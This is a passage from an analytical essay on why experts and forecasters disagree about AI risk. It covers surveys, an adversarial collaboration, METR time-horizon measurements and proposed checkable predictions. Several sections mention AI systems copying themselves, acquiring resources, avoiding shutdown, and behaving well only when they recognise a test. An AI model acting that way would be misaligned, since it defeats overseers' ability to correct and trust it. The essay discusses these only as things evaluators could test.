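That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The 15 percent is about four of the roughly 25 people who knew about scalable oversight. That group probably included most of the safety researchers, who chose their careers because they were already worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, three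 of them warnings about advanced technology, and none clearly changed anyone's mind. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

Respondents may also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Most didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the claim the phrase refers to. Similarly, 43 percent were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimisation", though many of them must use the method in their own work.

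Field's survey gave everyone the same definition of AGI, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents still split almost evenly on whether AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, with 42 percent agreeing that it was. Some may have answered with their own idea of AGI in mind. If they used the definition they were given, they were disagreeing about the future and not about the term.

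### Two months of argument

The most direct test put people who disagreed into prolonged discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises its 2024 report on the project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design the research together. This one ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The project followed a larger tournament in which the institute had found large disagreements between experts and general forecasters.

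Participants discussed one another's reasons and gave probabilities for events with written definitions. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

| Event | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
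| By 2100, AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% |
| Within 1,000 years, AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being | 30% | 40% |

The two groups almost agreed about how capable machines would become, but their estimates of the risk by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160. Neither group moved much towards the other in two months. If the disagreement had come mainly from different ideas of intelligence, it should have shown up in the first row.

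The institute's researchers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried to understand. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the gap. Different expectations about the longer term and different general outlooks explained more. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly, that people would respond to danger, and that anyone predicting something as extreme as extinction had to supply the proof. The concerned group thought that creating agents more capable than people was dangerous unless somebody showed otherwise.

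80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the last row of the table because even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the long run. That row covers a longer period than the second row and also counts lesser disasters. A steady yearly risk that added up to 30 percent over 1,000 years would come to about 2.7 percent by 2100. The sceptics' 0.12 percent is far below that, so they must expect most of the danger later, or expect harms that fall short of an existential catastrophe. A sceptic and a worried expert who argue about "the risk from AI" without naming a period or an outcome may therefore seem further apart than they are.

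The study shows that a very large disagreement can remain after careful people have agreed on the words. We can't use it to estimate what proportion of public arguments are only about words. Its twenty-two participants were chosen because they disagreed, and they had written definitions and plenty of time, unlike most people who argue about AI.

### Opponents write down what they agree on

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025 and soon came to stand for opposite views. The first describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman within a few years. In the second, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. That November, they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three of *AI 2027*'s authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen.

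They agree on more than their titles suggest:

- Until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do more or less everything people can, AI will be a normal technology. If strong AGI arrived in the near future, it would not be.
- Models will soon get top marks on most existing benchmarks, but they may still fail at mundane tasks at the end of the decade.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
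- Nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, so training alone can't keep it safe.
- People shouldn't let AI control critical systems by itself.
- Governments should be able to track what AI companies are doing, and should watch for a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research.

The first point removes a verbal dispute. Judging by the two titles, the authors seem to disagree about what kind of thing AI is. With "strong AGI" as a separate term, they can agree on what would follow from it and disagree about whether it will come soon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't.

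The one remaining disagreement affects almost every decision about how urgently to act, which a list of agreed points doesn't show. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it was hard to find a middle ground between the two views, and hard to understand one while committed to the other. That fits the two-month study, where the participants understood each other but hardly changed their views.

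### Replacing the word with something to check

The last step is to replace a claim such as "AI will soon be more intelligent than us" with one that both sides could check. A good replacement names the task, the people the AI is compared with, the conditions, the pass mark, the date and the judge. One example is "By the end of 2028, METR will find that an AI model succeeds at least 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours." Someone could accept or reject that prediction without having any opinion about intelligence.

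METR is a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. It measures a model's "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains as follows:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long the successful ones take.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed.
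4. The point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's 50 percent time horizon. There is also an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon still can't do everything people can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The people were also new to each task, like a new employee, so someone who knew the project would often have been quicker.

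Horizons have grown fast. In an April 2026 survey, the median expert on the panel of forecasters predicted that the best 80 percent horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. By then METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, because it had too few long tasks.

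An update on 20 November added longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, from 40 hours to 400, or ten working weeks, by late 2027.

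### What the time horizon leaves out

A time horizon is easier to check than "intelligence", but people can still misread it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means the time horizon can double at a steady rate without ability improving steadily.

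The choice of statistical model matters less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that had raised recent models' time horizons. Correcting it lowered them by up to 20 percent, which is a little more than a month of progress at the present pace.

A larger problem is that METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate. But Naam finds the gap widening, so horizons on real work may not catch up that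 soon.

METR's update also included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best models are improving at such tasks too. Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

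So a worried person can cite the figure for the working week and a sceptic the figures for the judgement tasks, and both will be correct. They disagree about whether, and how soon, skill at tasks with checkable answers will carry over to tasks that need judgement. That is a better question than whether the model is intelligent, because each new model provides some evidence on the answer.

### Naming a dangerous ability

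For the risk argument, the most useful replacements for the word "intelligence" are terms for abilities that could help a machine gain power. In the two-month study, one of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Answering this question requires no definition of intelligence, and an evaluator could test each ability separately.

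Another is how much AI speeds up AI research, which I. J. Good's argument about runaway improvement depends on. METR examined this inside Anthropic in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the increase probably came from AI's own contribution.

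The claim is precise, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. The report adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a sceptic who saw all of it might have reached a different figure.

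### Questions that separate the two sides

Testing a claim does little to settle a disagreement when both sides expect much the same result. Suppose a worried forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that AI will pass some test and a sceptic gives 70 percent. If it passes, someone undecided between them should raise their confidence in the worried forecaster from 50 to 53 percent. If the sceptic had said 20 percent, the same result would raise it to 80 percent.

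Many questions about benchmarks are of the first kind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree much more about what follows from high scores than about the scores.

Even the participants in the two-month study had limited success finding questions that would separate them. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to close about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, and near-term tests give only indirect evidence about that.

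### LeCun's and Mitchell's claims

Some of what LeCun and Mitchell say about AI can be restated as claims of this kind. The versions below are examples, and either researcher might want to change the details.

| Claim | A version both sides could check | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: LLMs of the 2023 type will soon disappear. | By mid-2028, no leading company's main AI product will rely on a network trained to predict text. | Whether a model that also learns from video still counts as the same type |
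| LeCun: Present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. | In a closed test, no current model can copy itself to new computers, pay for them and avoid removal for a month. | Which other abilities a takeover would need |
| LeCun: Engineers can give machines safe goals. | In thousands of varied runs, a model that sees no sign of a test never breaks its stated constraints. | Whether more capable machines would behave the same way |
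| LeCun: Human intelligence isn't general. | None | How to use the word "general" |
| Mitchell: AI lacks people's robust understanding. | On new puzzles, the best model loses more marks than people when irrelevant details change. | Whether a model that kept its marks would really understand |
| Mitchell: Superhuman AI isn't coming in the foreseeable future. | No system will meet the forecasting panel's definition of AGI by 2036. | Whether narrower systems could be dangerous sooner |
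| Mitchell: Insight into people's wishes brings more regard for them. | Models that predict people's wishes better also break fewer prohibitions when they see no sign of a test. | Whether a machine with a human-like upbringing would be different |
| Mitchell: A machine that wrecks the world to finish an errand isn't intelligent. | None | Which machines deserve the word |

The third claim shows how much testing a confident statement about safety needs. To be 95 percent sure that a model fails in fewer than one run in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a single failure. For one in a million, the tester needs about three million. The results apply only to situations like the ones in the test, so a model that behaves well because it recognises tests could pass.

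The dates in the table matter as much as the abilities. LeCun told Manyika that machines will one day match people in all domains. No observation could count against that, because "one day" sets no deadline. Mitchell's "foreseeable future" has the same problem until she says how many years she means.

The probability of an existential catastrophe can't be checked in this way. If LeCun calls the risk negligible and Tegmark puts it above 10 percent, both could say they were right after a century without a catastrophe, since an event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen. If a catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to check the estimates. People can only test the steps that lead to such an estimate, such as whether machines gain the abilities that bring power, whether they obey when nothing indicates that they are being monitored, and whether companies notice and correct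 a bad goal in time.
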